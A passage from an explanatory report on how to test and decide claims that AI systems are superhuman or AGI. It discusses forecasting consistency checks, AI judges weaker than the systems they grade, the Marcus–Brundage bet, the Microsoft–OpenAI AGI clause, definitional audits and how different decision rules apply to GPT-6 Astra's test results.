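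That correlation makes the checks a useful early warning, but they can't show that a system is superhuman. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless, yet its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. Developers can also remove contradictions by adjusting the answers afterwards, as in the table, but this barely improves the answers. The simplest checks may already be too easy. de Neufville says that forecasting agents have now learned that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes misapply probability in other ways.

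### Judges weaker than the system

A legal argument or a business plan may have no opponent, proof or early outcome to settle its quality, and it can be free of contradictions and still be bad, so somebody has to read it and judge it. If the system is better than its judges, they may miss its mistakes or mark good work as wrong.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how often this happens when AI models check physics solutions without seeing the correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the middle columns, so a judge that guesses gets about 50%.

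| Judge | Flawed solutions it flagged | Sound solutions it passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |

The eight judges averaged 63.7%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, so the small models near the top of the table best represent a judge that is weaker than the system it judges. These small models did little better than guessing. DeepSeek's model caught nearly every flawed solution only because it objected to almost every solution, flawed or not.

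A wrong answer key can make AI judges report errors in sound solutions and miss real errors in others. Without a key, Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with a wrong final answer. When the researchers told it that those wrong answers were correct, it flagged only 19%. People also find it difficult to check solutions. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

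A judge's mistakes matter more as the system improves. Suppose a system produces 1,000 solutions, of which 50 are flawed, and Fable 5 judges them with the error rates in the table. It will flag about 36 of the flawed solutions and 37 of the sound ones, so about half of the solutions it flags will be sound. Even if every solution were sound, Fable 5 would flag 3.9% of them. Testers could correct for this if they knew the judge's error rates, but they can measure those rates only on problems whose answers they know, and those problems are likely to be easier.

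One way to help a weak judge is to have two strong systems argue opposite sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%. But these judges lacked information more than ability, so a debater could settle a question by showing them a quotation. A judge who can't follow a piece of advanced physics may not recognise the decisive step even when a debater points to it.

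### The advantage of checkable fields

The fields with the best checks also produce the best evidence of superhuman ability. Ability in mathematics is easier to demonstrate than ability in business strategy, so the published evidence might look much the same whether a system was equally far ahead of people in both or excellent at mathematics and mediocre at strategy. Models may also actually be better in fields with good checks, since developers use the same automatic checks in training. Proofs are therefore an unrepresentative sample of what a system can do.

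In forecasting, skill at one kind of question may not carry over even to a closely related kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a party's victory would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Models did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted in November thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

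Questions about cause and effect are harder still to score, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, replay it many times and compare the results with an AI's forecast. This gives them a correct answer, but only about a game with much simpler rules than an economy.

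Testing real-world strategy would need similar comparisons. A retailer could randomly assign 200 similar shops to follow either an AI's plan or a manager's, then compare the two groups' profits after a year. A government deciding whether to go to war can't run such an experiment, and one good result might be luck. Questions of taste may have no correct answer, so anyone who claims that a system writes superhuman screenplays has to specify whose preferences count. Even a perfect record in mathematics wouldn't indicate whether those people will enjoy the film.

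## Turning the evidence into a verdict

Test results can't settle whether a system has general superhuman capability until someone chooses a rule for turning them into a yes or a no. Whoever applies the rule may have a stake in the answer. The rules proposed or used so far range from the terms of a friendly bet to a clause in a commercial contract.

### A table without a pass mark

A week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society checked it against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950. The first was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Another, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. For both, the society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from older models. Astra had not been tested directly on other proposed abilities.

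Some of the proposals would be hard to try on a language model. In Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures how many human jobs a machine could do acceptably, which would take a trial in every job.

The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and it did not say how many tests a system must pass. That describes the evidence fairly, but readers still have to decide how to treat an empty cell, where a model has no test result. Counting it as a failure would fail every new model on the day of its release, while ignoring it could let a model pass after a single test. Toby Walsh doubts that one test will ever be enough, given the word "general" in AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

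Huxiu argues that AI has not crossed the threshold, because the dispute would have ended if it had. But people with different definitions can keep disagreeing after a system has met one of those definitions.

### Eight tasks out of ten

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set a pass mark of at least eight tasks out of ten. They bet in December 2024 on whether AI systems would be able to meet it by the end of 2027. They left out physical work and describe the tasks as falling into three levels of difficulty.

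| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its characters and plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

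A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest to pass. This supports Forrester's complaint that the list goes beyond AGI. But a system that managed the discoveries and the proofs could pass without writing a good book or screenplay.

Those two tasks also look closest to success. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the day Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he also announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. But Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, and the bet requires discoveries made "with little or no human involvement". Under an amendment suggested later, an AI would need to succeed at the proof-checking task on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus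 (2026) wrote on 3 September that no AI had done any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, but that was before the mathematical results of October and November.

The two men will agree on the judges, so neither can declare himself the winner. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They can also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think an AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

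Marcus and Brundage don't say exactly how many systems may share the work. They rule out "10 completely separate systems" but allow some tailoring to each task, so the judges would have to decide how to treat three systems that each did a few tasks. Marcus's forecast for 2025, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, stated more clearly that no single system would solve more than four.

Eight is arbitrary, and seven or nine would have been equally defensible. But the two men agreed on it in advance, so neither can change it after seeing the results.

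### A margin in every family

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule. The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who ranked civilizations by the energy they could use. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with superintelligence at level 5.

Testers sort their tasks into families, such as web pages or software projects, with at least five tasks in each. A family counts as covered if the system's average quality reaches a threshold, and generality is the share of families covered:

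> *G* = (number of families in which *q̄*(*F*_j) ≥ τ_j) / *N*

- *q̄*(*F*_j) is the system's average quality score in family *j*, from 0 to 1.
- τ_j is the threshold for that family.
- *N* is the number of families.

A weighted geometric mean combines generality with nine other scores, including planning, memory, economic output and embodiment (ability in the physical world). Because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, a system with no physical ability would score zero overall, however well it did office work.

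Each of the ten scores also stops at 1, which can stand for the performance of a team of experts, so the index, like the AGI Score, can't show a lead over people. For superintelligence, Chojecki requires a significant margin over expert groups in every family, which can be written as:

> *q̄*_S(*F*_j) ≥ *q̄*_H(*F*_j) + *m*, for every family *j*

Here S is the system, H is the expert group and *m* is the margin. A system that far outperforms the experts in 99 families but ties with them in the hundredth does not qualify.

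The rule is still lenient within a family because it averages across tasks. Suppose experts score 0.8 on each of ten tasks, and a system scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. The system averages 0.9, so it passes with a margin of 0.1 despite always failing one task. The rule can also be impossible to satisfy. If experts average 0.95 in a family and quality can't exceed 1, no system can lead them by 0.1.

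Chojecki's lower levels depend on self-improvement as well as ability. Testers measure how much a system's capability grows for each unit of resources it spends on its own initiative, and whether it keeps working when the software around it changes. Both measurements are useful, but a system could outperform people at all their work without ever improving itself.

### A panel of experts

Deciding whether AI had reached AGI once had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. The companies later agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, according to documents that The Information reported on in 2024.

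On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a joint statement with Microsoft, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The panel's decision would have had two main effects:

- OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of new revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

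OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. An independent panel was a sensible answer to that conflict of interest, but the statement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply.

Six months later the companies stopped making their payments depend on the question. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. The statement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Greg Brockman confirmed in September that the term AGI no longer had any connection with the agreement. Huxiu reports that he called it more of a mission concept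 or a spiritual one.

### Who writes the rule

J. E. Aguilera Briones argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that anyone judging a claim of AGI should examine who wrote the definition as well as what it measures. The proposed procedure scores each definition on five criteria of how well it could settle a public dispute. It then adds an audit, which comes down to five questions:

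1. Who wrote the definition?
2. Who gains from a particular verdict?
3. Who certifies that a system has met it?
4. Can outsiders verify the result?
5. Who is allowed to change the definition?

The October 2025 agreement does well on outside verification but badly on the last question, because the two companies that stood to gain or lose from the verdict had the power to rewrite the terms and used it.

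Aguilera Briones compares a company that sets its own threshold for AGI with a company that writes the safety standard for its own products. The standard may be good, but the public has reason to be suspicious of it. The public also has reason to be suspicious when a company chooses its own benchmarks, because a company with results from 20 tests can publish accurate scores for only the three on which its model did best.

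A claimant can also change standards between announcements. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had declared AGI earlier in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. No public authority could correct him or Brockman. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

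Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, judging the claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capability, such as Levels of AGI | Not certified |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not certified |
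| Speed of learning new skills | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague to measure | No verdict |

The evidence was the same throughout, so the definitions account for all the differences. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others still need to repeat the scoring to see whether they get the same results.

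### Four rules applied to GPT-6 Astra

Even with one definition, the verdict can depend on how evaluators combine the results. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because the September claims were about it, although OpenAI released a successor in November.

Most of Astra's published scores are no use for this purpose. Eight of the best-known, from 100% on ExploitBench to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, average 73%, but we don't know whether a person would average 90% or 10% on the same tests. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, concludes from such scores that Astra can match or beat people when a task has clear rules but often fails when the work is long and vague. That may be right, but showing it would require human scores on the same tests.

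Four of the results described earlier allow some comparison with people. On the Remote Labor Index, 50% means the AI has even odds against the professional.

| Test | People compared | Astra | People | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Members of the public | 99.9 | 48 | +51.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Members of the public | 62.7 | 48 | +14.7 |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | People without special expertise | 96.8 | 90.8 | +6.0 |
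| Remote Labor Index | Experienced freelancers | 21 | 50 | −29 |
| Epoch AI's workplace tasks | Epoch AI's staff | 65 | Not measured | Probably behind |

The comparisons are good enough to show how the rules differ, but they are rough. For example, the human score for ARC-AGI-3 is OpenAI's estimate for the public games, while Astra played the private ones.

**Average.** Across the three tests with human scores, Astra leads humans by an average of 9.6 points with the Provider Adapter and trails them by 2.8 with the Standard harness. The verdict also depends on the freelancers' score. Every human project in the Remote Labor Index was a success, so someone could give the freelancers 100 instead of 50. Astra would then trail by 7 points even with the adapter.

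Astra fails the **every domain** standard because it is behind the freelancers whichever harness and human score the testers use. Of the four verdicts, only this one needs no further evidence about the other tests.

One way to reach a verdict is to count the tasks on which a system leads. Astra leads on two of the three tests with human scores, so it passes a rule that requires more than half. If Epoch AI's tasks count as a loss, it leads on two out of four and fails. In both cases, it fails a rule that requires 80%. The published results also provide little evidence about most of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, such as following a film or writing an obituary.

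**No known failure.** Astra does worse than people on complete freelance projects, so it has at least one known weakness. If the rule allows failures on a small share of the work, the verdict depends on how much of the work is such projects, which nobody has measured. Nor has anyone published a search for Astra's other weaknesses that states how much effort went into it.

Suppose a later version scored 60% on the Remote Labor Index and did better work than Epoch AI's staff, with its other scores unchanged. It would pass the average, every-domain and count rules on these four tests. The no-known-failure rule still could not be applied until someone carried out the search.

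The most useful missing result is probably a score on GDPval, which compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for Astra, so it is unclear whether the model meets the company's own economic definition of AGI. Testers would also need to give all the tests to the same group of people, because the choice of people might explain some of the difference between tests. In the table, Astra beats members of the public and loses to professionals.

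### A reporting form

If every claim came with the same basic facts, readers could apply whichever rule they prefer. The form below follows the five parts of a claim and uses Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result at max effort as an example.

| Part | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The range, who chose the tasks, and whether the claim covers the average, most or all of them | 55 private puzzle games chosen by ARC Prize; most levels |
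| People | Who they were, how many took part, and which of their scores the system had to beat | Ten members of the public per game; the median of those who finished a level |
| System | Version, harness, tools, time and cost | GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter; about $315 per game |
| Margin and reliability | Size of the lead, success across repeats, known weaknesses and the effort spent looking for them | Fewer actions than people on 96% of levels |
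| Source of correct answers | Who or what decided, and whether they gain from the verdict | The rules of each game; ARC Prize ran the test |

The example supports the clear but modest claim that Astra usually learns these games in fewer actions than people who can solve them. The reliability entry is incomplete because it doesn't show how often Astra would repeat the result on the same game. Anyone making such a claim should fill in the tasks, the people and the decision rule before running the tests, and list any results they leave out.

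### Whether anyone needs a verdict

Many decisions depend on particular abilities. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how well the software does that, and knowing whether it has general intelligence would add very little. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes this argument about education. Bauschard doesn't think Astra has proved to be AGI, but says that AI can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI.

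Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) argues that dependence on AI matters more than test results. A bank might reorganise its work around AI until its staff could no longer do the work themselves, even if the AI had never passed a test of AGI. A model that passed every test but was never used outside the laboratory would change little.

The main reply is that people use the word anyway. Aguilera Briones points out that a declaration of AGI can move share prices, trigger or delay regulation, and change what governments buy or build. Without an agreed rule, the people who make these declarations will in practice decide when the threshold has been crossed.

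Microsoft and OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing the verdict in their contract with dates. Lawmakers could often avoid it by naming a specific ability. A law covering any system that can find unknown flaws in widely used software would need a test of only that ability, instead of the definition, test and judge that a law covering "AGI" would need.

Naming abilities works less well for decisions about tasks that nobody has tested. A government planning for AI's effects on 500 occupations can't wait for a trial in each, so it would help to know whether success in 50 is a good guide to the rest. A verdict based on an average or a majority wouldn't settle this, because a system can pass either rule and still fail badly at any particular job. A high score in every family of tasks, followed by a long search that found few weaknesses, would be a much better guide.
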